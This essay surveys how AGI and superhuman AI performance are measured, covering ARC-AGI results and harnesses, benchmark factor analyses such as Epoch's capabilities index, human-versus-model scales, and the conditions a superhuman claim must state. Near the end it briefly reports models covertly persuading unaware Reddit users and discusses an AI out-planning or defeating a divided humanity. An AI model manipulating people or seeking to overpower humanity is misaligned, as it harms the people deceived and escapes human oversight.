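In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, uses small games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, discover the goal and plan how to reach it.

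According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people scored 97% and 98% on the original private test of ARC-AGI-1. For ARC-AGI-2, between 2 and 10 members of the public tried each puzzle, and at least two solved it. This shows that people can solve every puzzle, but not that a typical person would get full marks. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, gives these results for models released in autumn 2026:

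| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |
| Muse Spark Open | 89.0% | 57.5% | 0.4% |

The leading models score close to the maximum on all three tests. Other models do fairly well on the grid puzzles and very badly on the games, which suggests that they find it much easier to solve a stated puzzle than to work out what the puzzle is. The software around a model, called a harness, may also explain part of the gap.

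ARC Prize uses two harnesses for the games. With the Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the Standard scores, which put the leading models in a different order:

| Model | ARC-AGI-3, Standard | ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter |
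|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

OpenAI had complained about this in July. Its GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% in the official test, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that agents do best when they remember what they have done. ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up without company-specific features keeps comparisons fair. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models on equal terms, but the Provider Adapter is closer to the conditions under which people played, since people keep their train of thought from one move to the next.

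Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 &amp; 3 Agents*, shows that an agent can learn a game's rules by keeping notes, without any change to its underlying model. The agent runs an open model on limited hardware with no internet connection. In each game, it tests ideas with short sequences of moves and records in files which rules it has confirmed and which it has ruled out. It scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard without any training on the test games.

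ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also provides direct evidence about efficiency. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. With the Standard harness, raising its reasoning effort from medium to maximum increased its score from 38.6% to 62.7% and reduced the cost from about $48,000 to about $26,000, because it finished the games in fewer moves.

ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. If experience is measured in moves, Astra's result meets the efficiency part of this definition for one kind of game, but this measure leaves out what the model learned before the game began. In 2025, the winners of ARC Prize's competition needed hundreds of thousands of artificial practice puzzles to score 24% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that in 2026 a model with 76 million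 parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on that test's public leaderboard. By Chollet's definition, this could be a greater achievement than a frontier model's 95%, depending on how much practice the small model had.

Dhar and colleagues object that scores on the first two ARC tests don't reliably predict which models people prefer to use. This matters when choosing a model for office work, but it is a weaker objection to the tests as measures of learning, because people may prefer a model for its knowledge or manner. ARC Prize plans a fourth test for early 2027, on inventing new ideas rather than applying known ones.

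### Measuring machines against educated adults

A third approach takes human abilities as the standard. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and many co-authors defined artificial general intelligence as matching or exceeding "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They divided these abilities into ten equally weighted domains: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. The list comes from a theory of human intelligence that psychologists developed through statistical analysis of test scores.

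On this measure, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories. The domain scores are more informative than the total, because a system with seven points out of ten in every domain would score 70%, as would one with full marks in seven domains and nothing in the other three. If long-term memory were one of those three, the second system might be useless for a job that required it to remember the previous week.

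The scale also stops at the level of an educated adult. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics, so a later model can't score higher there, even if it helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis, as Claude did in 2026. That ceiling is reasonable for a test of whether machines have caught up with people, but it prevents the test from measuring how far they have surpassed them.

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed "levels of AGI" that include a level above human performance. The framework separates performance from generality, so a system can reach a given level either in a narrow area or across a wide range of mental tasks.

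| Level | Standard |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

This makes it easy to describe a chess program as superhuman but narrow, and an early chatbot as general but only emerging. It is harder to place a system that is better than everyone at some tasks and worse than a novice at others. The scheme requires a given level on most tasks, so the placement depends on which tasks are listed and how many count as "most". The human comparison groups would also have to be much larger than usual. The ten professionals in the Metaculus forecasting tournament were strong forecasters, but ten people are too few to locate the 99th percentile. In 2026, Google DeepMind added a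 cognitive framework that divides general intelligence into separate mental abilities, which suits uneven systems better than a single level does.

### Whether people are general

All these comparisons with people assume that human intelligence is a good model of generality. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun, 2026) rejects this assumption. It argues that evolution made people good at what mattered for survival, and that we seem general to ourselves only because we can't see our blind spots.

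Goldfeder and colleagues use Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history, as their main example. Carlsen shows how far a person can adapt to chess, yet ordinary computers now play much better. From this, they conclude that people in general are bad at chess and that Carlsen is good only by human standards. Many animals can also do things that people do badly or not at all, such as finding their way by echoes.

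Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed. Hassabis called brains "extremely general". Both argue that the brain is general in the way a Turing machine is, because with enough time, memory and data it could learn anything a computer can compute.

Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people are neither universal nor general in Hassabis's sense. They doubt that brains are equivalent to Turing machines, and argue that even if they were, people have such limited time, memory and attention that they could handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

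A patient person with pencil and paper could, in principle, follow a chess program's instructions and play better than Carlsen. But if the program needed a billion steps to choose a move and the person did one each second, the move would take more than thirty years. Ability in principle is therefore a very weak standard, and Goldfeder and colleagues are right to demand more. However, people also invented chess and built machines that play it better than they can. A list of what one unaided person can do leaves out much of what makes human intelligence seem general.

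The claim about a tiny fraction of possible problems is also weaker than it sounds, because most mathematically possible problems have no pattern that anyone could learn. This is partly why Legg and Hutter excluded environments that no program can describe. If failing at patternless problems makes people specialised, then every possible mind is specialised, and the word no longer distinguishes a person from a chess program. Both sides could accept that people are much more general than Deep Blue and much less general than AIXI, but they would still disagree about whether human abilities should be the target for AI.

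Goldfeder and colleagues say a good target must be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and that the usual definitions of general intelligence each fail at least one of these conditions. In their view, universal intelligence isn't feasible, the ten-domain definition calls human abilities "general" when they are not, and a definition based on most economically valuable work would require endless testing.

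They propose "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" instead. A system has it if it can learn to outperform people at any task they can do, and can also learn useful tasks they can't do. The measure is how quickly the system learns new tasks, and it doesn't have to master everything in advance.

Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal is close to Chollet's definition, but it lacks his correction for priors and experience. Suppose one system learns to read X-rays in an hour from a million examples, while another takes a week but needs only a hundred. The first learns in less time, but the second might be far better for a rare disease, which has few examples. Goldfeder and colleagues don't specify which kind of speed counts, and they leave the question of what makes a task useful to other work. Speed across "any task" is also no easier to assess than performance, since someone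 still has to choose a sample of tasks.

Goldfeder and colleagues sum up their case for specialisation by saying that the AI that folds our proteins should not be the one that folds our laundry. Yet their definition requires a single system that could learn to do either task better than people. Most people would call such a system extremely general, whatever it later specialised in. The proposal makes more sense as engineering advice to use a broadly capable learner to produce specialists as needed.

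### What the No Free Lunch theorem proves

The argument for specialisation relies partly on the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. According to the theorem, all programs that search for the best solution to a problem do equally well on average across all possible problems, provided that every problem counts equally and no program checks the same solution twice. Wolpert had proved a similar result for programs that learn from examples.

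For example, a program might see the first two digits of a three-digit binary sequence and have to predict the third. There are eight possible sequences: 000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110 and 111. If the program always repeats the second digit, it is right for 000, 011, 100 and 111, and wrong for the other four. Any other rule also gets four right, because each opening pair is followed by 0 in one sequence and by 1 in another, so a more intelligent program would do no better across all eight.

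The result depends on giving all eight sequences equal weight. If the digits record whether it rained on three successive days, 000 and 111 will probably be more common than 010 and 101, because wet and dry weather tend to last. Guessing that the third digit will match the second then works better than chance. Legg and Hutter's formula also uses unequal weights, so AIXI can outscore other agents without contradicting the theorem.

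The theorem therefore shows, as Goldfeder and colleagues say, that a learner needs some assumptions about the world and that no method is best for every conceivable problem. A system could still exceed people at everything people care about, because the problems it does worse on could be patternless ones that nobody wants to solve. The theorem doesn't favour specialists either, since a program designed for protein folding does no better, averaged over all possible problems, than one designed for nothing in particular.

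Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that if a system divides a fixed amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each gets almost none. This rules out training separately for every possible task, but the tasks people care about are limited in number and often overlap. For example, someone who has learned algebra doesn't have to start again to learn physics.

Whether a specialised model does better than a general one in practice depends on how much its task has in common with others. Goldfeder and colleagues cite AlphaFold, which used a design specific to predicting protein shapes and made dramatic progress on that problem. They also note that training on several tasks can make a model worse when the tasks compete for its capacity. In the test of predicting journal tiers, too, small models with specialised training beat much larger general ones. But Dhar and colleagues argue that learning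 n related tasks together tightens the bound on the gap between a model's errors in training and on new examples by a factor of about √n. With 100 related tasks, the bound would be about a tenth as large, though the model's actual errors may not fall by as much.

A general system can also use specialised systems. If a language model runs a chess program to choose its moves, the combination can discuss the history of chess and still beat Carlsen. Goldfeder and colleagues recommend building such combinations deliberately, and note that some large models already send different inputs to different specialised parts of their networks. The language model in this example would test as a mediocre chess player without its tools and as better than any person with them.

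## A single score from many tests

Researchers can also derive the weights for different tasks from test scores, instead of fixing them in a definition. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. A single number, the general factor or *g*, can therefore summarise much of the variation in people's test scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that it typically accounts for 40–60% of that variation. Researchers have found a similar factor in AI by treating models as the people and benchmarks as the tests.

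### How many scores become one

A single score makes sense only if the same models tend to do well on different benchmarks. Epoch AI compared more than a dozen benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding.

Principal component analysis (PCA) is one way to summarise such correlations. A graph can show each model as a point, with its mathematics score on the horizontal axis and its coding score on the vertical axis. If the two scores are closely correlated, the points lie near a slanted line, and a model's position along the line summarises both scores well. This line is the first principal component. If the correlation is 0.8 and both scores have the same spread, 90% of the variance (a measure of how spread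 out the points are) lies along the line and 10% across it.

With forty benchmarks, the graph would have forty dimensions, but PCA works the same way. It finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most remaining variance, and so on.

PCA needs a score for every model on every benchmark, but most of these scores don't exist. Old models never took the newer tests, and developers rarely run old tests on new models. Epoch AI's main measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), gets around this with item response theory, a method from education for comparing students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives this formula for the score a model should get on a benchmark:

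expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

- C is the model's capability, which is its ECI score.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.
- α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases.

Two benchmarks of equal difficulty can have very different slopes. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4:

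| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

A steep slope makes it easy to separate models whose capability is close to the benchmark's difficulty. The benchmark barely distinguishes among models far above that level, which all score close to 100%, or among models far below it, which all score close to 0%.

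The formula also lets us compare models that took different tests. Suppose two tests each have a slope of 0.1, and an old model scores 50% on one and 27% on the other. By the formula, the second test is 10 points harder. A new model takes only the harder test and scores 73%, which puts it 10 points above that test's difficulty and 20 points above the old model. It should therefore score about 88% on the easier test, which it has not taken.

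A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the known scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 of the roughly 6,800 possible scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index now combines 41 benchmarks, and a model gets a higher score for doing well on the harder ones.

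### What the points mean

The formula depends only on the difference between capability and difficulty, so its result stays the same if you add 50 points to both, or if you double both and halve the slopes. Epoch AI therefore had to choose a scale, and it set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the scale is arbitrary, ratios between scores are meaningless. GPT-5's score is 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on this scale, but it was more than a third higher on the scale that Ho and colleagues used.

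According to Epoch AI, a rise from 100 to 110 on the index should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This assumes that every benchmark has the same S-shaped curve, apart from its difficulty and slope. Another curve might fit the benchmark scores about as well and keep the models in much the same order, but widen some gaps and narrow others. The index is therefore better evidence of which model is ahead than of how far ahead it is.

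This makes changes in the speed of progress hard to interpret. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. Time horizons, METR's measure of sustained work, also began to grow faster that year. Reasoning models arrived at about the same time and may have caused both changes. But many of the benchmarks released since then test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are best at, so part of the acceleration may come from the choice of tests. When Ho and colleagues tried their method for detecting accelerations on simulated data that contained none, it falsely detected one 38% of the time.

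The score is nevertheless useful for prediction. In Ho and colleagues' data, it accounted for 85% of the variation in time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. When there is no direct test of whether a model can do long software tasks, the combined score is usually a better guide than any one benchmark.

### How much one factor explains

The general factor is much more important in some studies than in others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied PCA to the data behind the index, after filling in missing scores with estimates from similar models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed more models, on ten standard benchmarks. Krakauer used only models with scores on all five of his benchmarks, and also reports a 2024 study by David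 Ilić and Gilles Gignac.

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variation that one factor explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Created since 2023 | About half |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

Part of the difference comes from the range of models. If a psychologist tested five-year-olds together with adults, the general factor would look very strong, because the adults would do better on everything. Testing old and new AI models together has a similar effect. When Krakauer removed the general improvement over time, by measuring how far each model was above or below the trend for its release date, the factor's share fell from 90% to 77%.

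The choice of benchmarks also matters. Krakauer's five cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, graduate-level science and coding, all mainly in text. Epoch AI's data include tests of operating a computer, understanding videos and building factories in a computer game, so one factor unsurprisingly explains less of the variation in scores.

Using few benchmarks also slightly raises the share of variance that the first component explains. If every pair of K benchmarks has the same correlation r, that share is (1 + (K − 1)r) / K. At a correlation of 0.71, the average in Krakauer's data after he removed the trend, the share is 77% with five benchmarks and 72% with forty. Five uncorrelated benchmarks would still give 20%.

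Krakauer argues that the general factor has become weaker. It accounted for 92% of the variance on five benchmarks among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among seven released between April and September 2024. On four benchmarks, it fell as low as 64% after reasoning models appeared, though only four of those models had scores on all four benchmarks. Krakauer's explanation is that developers at first all built larger versions of the same kind of model, then began to specialise.

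With so few models, one or two unusual ones could have caused the decline. The earlier group also ranged from Llama 2, the weakest of the 19 models, to much stronger ones such as GPT-4. The later models were probably closer in ability, and several benchmarks had become too easy to distinguish them well. Both would weaken the correlations even if no developer had specialised.

Krakauer also looks for specialisation by subtracting the general factor from the scores. Seven of the ten remaining correlations are negative, which he interprets as evidence that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. But subtracting each model's overall level forces its better results to balance its worse ones. With five benchmarks that count about equally, the remaining correlations must average about −0.25 for any set of models, and Krakauer's average is −0.24. The remaining positive correlations are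 more informative, such as those between competition mathematics and graduate-level science, and between school arithmetic and coding.

### "Deep" and "contingent" explanations

Epoch AI describes two ways a single factor could dominate models' test scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, so developers who improve that ability improve performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities that each take separate work to improve. Developers do all of this work because customers want models that can do many things, so the scores still rise together.

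Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world, but the difference matters for untested tasks. In a deep world, a model with a record score would probably also be unusually good at planning a hospital, while in a contingent world that would depend on whether its developer had trained it for something similar.

AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. But language models trained only to predict web text soon did better at many language tasks than programs designed for those tasks.

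Epoch AI found some evidence for the contingent explanation in the second principal component of its data, which it named "Claudiness". Models score highly on this component if they are good at agentic tasks, such as office work or operating a computer, but bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models with the highest scores were all versions of Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

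Anthropic, which makes Claude, had concentrated on coding agents, and this did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared actual scores with their formula's predictions. Claude models tended to do better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark.

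Epoch AI acknowledges that Claudiness is only weak evidence, because the component is barely large enough to distinguish from chance. Developers also spend heavily on training data for particular industries, which would make sense in a contingent world, but they might do the same in a deep world if training on one industry's tasks also improved performance elsewhere.

The general factor could also partly reflect model size. Kearns studied results on 19 reasoning and language tasks and found a dominant factor that made up 72% of the variation explained by all the factors together. This factor rose with the number of parameters, which accounted for 47% of its variation. Kearns concludes that the factor is largely a proxy for size and proposes a statistical model that treats size separately and allows for the S-shaped relationship between ability and scores. In that model, the dominant factor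 splits into two that make up 41% and 36%.

The evidence that size was responsible is mixed. A version that included the S-shape but left out size produced almost the same split, so allowing for size probably didn't break up the dominant factor. Holding size constant reduced the average correlation between tasks only from 0.64 to 0.48. Even if the factor did follow size closely, the deep explanation could still be right, because developers could be improving a real general ability by making models larger.

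Psychologists have had a similar argument about *g* in people. In 1916, Godfrey Thomson proposed that scores on mental tests are correlated because each test draws on many small abilities, some of which it shares with other tests. The same could be true of AI. Mathematics and coding both require a model to follow instructions and keep track of many steps, so training on either could help with the other without improving a general ability that underlies all the tests.

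Epoch AI suggests testing the explanations with a benchmark that measures something unusual, to see whether the results follow the general factor. The difficulty is that outsiders don't know what developers have trained their models on. Haznitrama and colleagues' benchmark, NeuroCognition, comes fairly close. It adapts three tests that psychologists use to examine people:

- completing a grid of patterns by working out the rule
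- searching boxes for hidden tokens without reopening boxes that can't contain one
- sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning.

Across ten models, Haznitrama and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between the overall result and the average of 11 standard benchmarks, which favours the deep explanation. But results on the picture version of the pattern test barely correlated with that average (0.09). They correlated strongly with results on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 (0.87), although only six models had taken both tests. The samples are too small to be conclusive, but the results suggest that much ability carries over between tasks and that abstract visual reasoning may need separate work.

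If the world is mostly contingent, progress could still be very broad. Epoch AI sees no obvious limit to how many tasks developers could train models on, but developers would have to pay for each improvement. Scores would keep rising on all the tests only as long as investment kept growing.

### Whether the score measures the right thing

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A mathematics benchmark is supposed to measure mathematical ability, but Kearns describes several ways it can fail. The model may have seen the answers during training, the answer key may contain mistakes, or the result may depend on trivial details. In some tests, changing the names in an arithmetic problem has greatly altered models' scores.

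Kearns argues that combining many benchmarks can give a reliable estimate even if each one is flawed. This works for independent errors, such as mistakes in different answer keys, because they tend to cancel out, but not for errors that are all in the same direction. If a developer trains a model to do well on popular benchmarks in general, the combined score will also be too high. Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more than others.

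One way to check a combined score is to see whether it predicts results on a task that wasn't used to calculate it. Kearns left out each of the 19 tasks in turn and used the weaker models' results on that task to predict the strongest models' results. Kearns's own method was more accurate than PCA on 12 of the 19, though the average difference was small and could be due to chance (p = 0.64). On average, both methods predicted much better than model size alone, which suggests that they measure more than size.

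The choice of benchmarks also determines which abilities count. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two would roughly double its influence, even if the questions stayed the same. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* therefore gives separate scores for mathematics and software engineering, and a model can score 155 overall but 160 in mathematics. The main index contains almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch AI added 34 of them to calculate a score for that field.

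Strategic judgement is another ability the index may miss. Ho and colleagues' index puts GPT-5 well above o3-mini, at 2.65 against 2.29. Yet o3-mini came first in Allen and McDonald's battery simulation, and GPT-5 fell below the student average. One simulation is not enough to show that o3-mini is the better strategist, but a company choosing a model to make its main decisions shouldn't assume that the model with the higher index score will make better ones.

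### Adding people to the scale

In principle, the same formula could also compare models with people. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried this by treating groups of people as models and entering their published scores on the same benchmarks. The result made no sense, because average people ranked as more capable than experts in a field.

This happened because researchers had mostly given average people common-sense tests and experts hard science tests. Models used to score poorly on the common-sense tests, so the formula rated those tests as hard and gave average people high scores for passing them. In one visual test of simple physics, all three volunteers got full marks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, highly educated people from other fields scored 22%, less than they could expect from guessing.

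More human scores would help, but they wouldn't remove the underlying problem. Suppose a person gets 100% on a puzzle test and 22% on a science test, while a model gets 30% and 80%. The science test seems harder for the person, and the puzzle test seems harder for the model. A single scale has to rank one test as harder, so it will be wrong about either the person or the model.

The lab tried leaving out eight of the 38 benchmarks, mostly ones that people find easy. Average people then scored 0.55, skilled generalists 1.54, experts 2.54 and committees of experts 2.97, while GPT-5 scored 2.81. This order is more sensible, but leaving out the tests people do best on makes models look better by comparison.

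A version from September 2026 instead uses four scales, or axes. Each person or model has four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄, and each benchmark has four weights, a₁ to a₄, which represent how much each ability matters for it:

expected score = g + (1 − g) × S(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

Here d is the benchmark's difficulty, S is the same S-shaped curve as before, and g is the score from guessing, such as 25% on a test with four options. The formula predicted missing scores much better than a single axis did, which is good evidence that one number isn't enough to compare people with models.

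The researchers named each axis after the benchmarks that depend on it most purely. They also placed nine human groups on the axes, from average people to committees of experts, including two groups of high-school students. The table shows where the best models stood at the end of August 2026.

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI-1 and 2, visual physics | Probably above average people, but below experts |
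| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Chemistry, biology, GPQA, FrontierMath | Above all nine groups |
| Agentic capabilities | Freelance projects, long programming tasks | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | Older tests of general knowledge and reading | Below people, but nobody has tested the latest models |

The best model got 81% on a set of chemistry questions, while people with PhDs in chemistry got 43%. This result is less impressive than it sounds because the questions reward remembering facts from across the whole field. The science axis also puts every model since 2023 above all the human groups, which would be hard to believe if it measured the ability to do scientific research.

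The position on fluid intelligence is probably out of date. The researchers expected models to reach expert level in spring 2027, but the leading models of autumn 2026 are already near the maximum score on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, two of the three main benchmarks for that axis.

Even four axes can hide differences between people and models. In the box-searching test, Haznitrama and colleagues found that people mainly had trouble remembering where they had looked, and did almost perfectly when they could see a record of their moves. Models had this record all along, but several still failed almost completely on the hardest picture version. GPT-5's average score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when it got a text description along with the picture, although the text added no new information. A person and a model could therefore get the same score for different reasons.

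The formula also assumes that a strong ability can make up for a weak one. That may be reasonable for an exam with many kinds of questions, but someone who knows a lot of science and can't carry out a plan would still run a laboratory badly. The researchers tried a formula in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, but the calculation didn't settle on an answer.

A more basic weakness is that the researchers had only 6% of the possible scores, or about six for each person or model. Many different sets of abilities and weights fit so few scores equally well, and repeated runs of the calculation at first produced different axes. To get consistent axes, the researchers had to add two assumptions. They required experts to be at least as good as skilled generalists at everything, and committees to be at least as good as their members. They also favored, but did not require, solutions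 in which each new model in a series was better than the last.

Both assumptions are plausible, but they affect the results. A chemist isn't necessarily better at abstract puzzles than a well-educated person in another job. A forecast of steady improvement also partly reflects the assumption that new models improve.

Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed people differently from the other six. The table above shows the majority result. In the other four, the best models were still below average people on fluid intelligence but were about to overtake all nine human groups on agentic tasks. Both placements fit the scores equally well. The human positions on the agentic axis depend on only a few measurements, so testing more people on long practical tasks would probably do more to settle which placement is right than testing more models.

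## What a claim of superhuman performance must specify

A claim that a system is superhuman at something has to state which people it outperforms, at exactly what task and under what conditions. Chess is an unusually clear case, because the Elo system, which players use for their ratings, also predicts results:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating) / 400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. The curve has the same S-shape as Epoch AI's formula but uses an opponent's rating in place of a benchmark's difficulty.

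The best chess programs have ratings of about 3700, and the best person about 2837. This 863-point gap gives a program an expected score of 0.993 per game, so the person could expect one or two draws in 100 games. Deep Blue's estimated rating was 2850, which would give it an expected score of 0.52 against the same person. Today's best programs and Deep Blue are all rated above the best human, but Deep Blue's advantage is too small to show up reliably in a short match.

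Programs earn their ratings mostly by playing each other, so comparing them with human ratings takes some extrapolation. But even if 3700 were 300 points too high, the program's expected score would still be 0.96. Under ordinary conditions, there is no real doubt about who is better. Changing any one of the conditions can still reverse the verdict:

| What changes | The program is ahead | The program is behind |
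|---|---|---|
| The people | The world champion plays alone | The champion uses a stronger program |
| The resources | Both sides start with the same pieces | The champion starts with an extra queen |
| The task | Standard chess | A new variant that both sides see for the first time that day |
| The measure | Average result over many games | Judging certain blocked positions that chess programs have tended to misread |

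### The people in the comparison

CheXNet, a program from 2017, detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. When its developers compared it with four radiologists, it did better than three of them and worse than the best. Fewer than 1% of people are radiologists, so CheXNet also outperformed more than 99% of people. Whether it was superhuman depends on whether "human" refers to people in general, most radiologists or the best radiologists.

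Four radiologists are also too few to represent the profession. If CheXNet had been only as good as the typical radiologist, it would still have had a 31% chance of beating at least three of four radiologists chosen at random.

Comparing a system with the best person alive avoids having to choose a typical specialist, but it means a system can become superhuman without improving. If only one radiologist could beat a program, for example, the program would become superhuman when that radiologist died.

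A team can outperform its best member, but adding people doesn't always help. In the Metaculus tournament, the combined forecast of all the bots was much worse than that of the ten best, and pooling human opinions can also give a worse result. A claim to outperform a team therefore needs to state how its members work together, as well as who they are.

An AI system can also outperform every individual without outperforming humanity as a whole. Suppose a system writes software five times as fast as the best programmer, and just as well. It is superhuman compared with any one person, but a few dozen good programmers dividing the work could finish a large project sooner. The comparison changes again if the system's owner runs a million copies. The claim must specify whether it concerns one copy against one person or all the copies against everyone.

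Comparing an AI system with all of humanity is hard to interpret because humanity never acts as a single unit. The combined abilities of eight billion people matter in a conflict only to the extent that people can coordinate them. An AI system could therefore defeat a divided humanity without being more capable than a united one.

Some AI safety writers use "overwhelming superintelligence" for a system capable enough to out-plan all of humanity. Others object that whether a system overwhelms people depends partly on those people's defences, so the word "overwhelming" describes the world as well as the system's intelligence. The definition of "strategically superhuman" agents had the same problem because it combined skill with resources.

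### Money, time and attempts

In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. People recruited online had averaged about 64% on a comparable set, so o3 was apparently superhuman by their standard. But o3 cost about $3,000 per puzzle, while a person can solve one for about $5.

Most of the money went on repeated attempts, because o3 tried each puzzle 1,024 times before settling on an answer. A hundred puzzles took 5.7 billion tokens, or 57 million each. For $3,000, someone could have paid 600 people $5 each to try the same puzzle and used their most common answer. For $5, they could have bought one or two of o3's attempts, but the 87.5% score doesn't measure how accurate those would have been.

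Whether the cost matters depends on the purpose. A company that wants a new drug would pay 600 times the human price for a solution that no person could find, but not for work that its staff already do well. "Better than people at any price" and "better than people at the same price" are both reasonable claims, but o3's result supports only the first. A claim about cost also needs a date, because prices fall quickly.

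Time limits can favour either side. The Metaculus bots did about as well as the professionals despite having far less time per question, which is more impressive than a tie with equal time. Someone who needed a forecast within two hours would have good reason to prefer the bots.

### The exact task

The short name of a task can leave out many restrictions. In 2019, an OpenAI program beat the world champions at Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five choose their characters from a long list. The match allowed only a small part of that list. Much of the skill in Dota 2 is knowing how different characters work together, so the result is stronger evidence of superhuman performance with those characters than of superhuman performance in the full game.

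Superhuman persuasion is harder to define. In one experiment, language models were better than most people at changing the views of users on a Reddit forum for debating opinions. The users didn't know they were talking to machines, which drew ethical criticism. The models had also read users' earlier posts to tailor their arguments, which would help in sales but not in a televised speech that is the same for every viewer. People who visit a debating forum may also be unusually willing to change their minds. A model could be superhuman at getting someone to concede a point online or donate $5, and still be much worse than a good recruiter at persuading someone to make a major commitment, such as joining a monastery.

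Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, treats a task as a set of instances. The task of solving mazes, for example, includes infinitely many mazes of different sizes and layouts. A system that solves 80% of the mazes on a test is probably better than one that solves 50%, but the percentages don't show whether either system is good, because the mazes may all have been trivial. Burden recommends measuring capabilities instead, such as the largest maze that a system can reliably solve. A claim like "solves mazes up to 50 squares wide more reliably than any person" is more precise, and people can understand it without having seen the test.

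Measuring capabilities takes more work, because a tester has to know which features make an instance difficult and then vary them. Burden points out that the number of tests grows exponentially with the number of features. If a tester tries ten values of each feature, two features require 100 mazes and six require a million. For an open-ended task such as running a company, nobody can list all the features, let alone test every combination.

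### Average and worst-case performance

Burden also imagines a version of Deep Blue that can defeat a world champion but loses to an amateur, and asks whether it would be "good at chess". This has since become a practical question, because strong Go programs have lost to amateurs.

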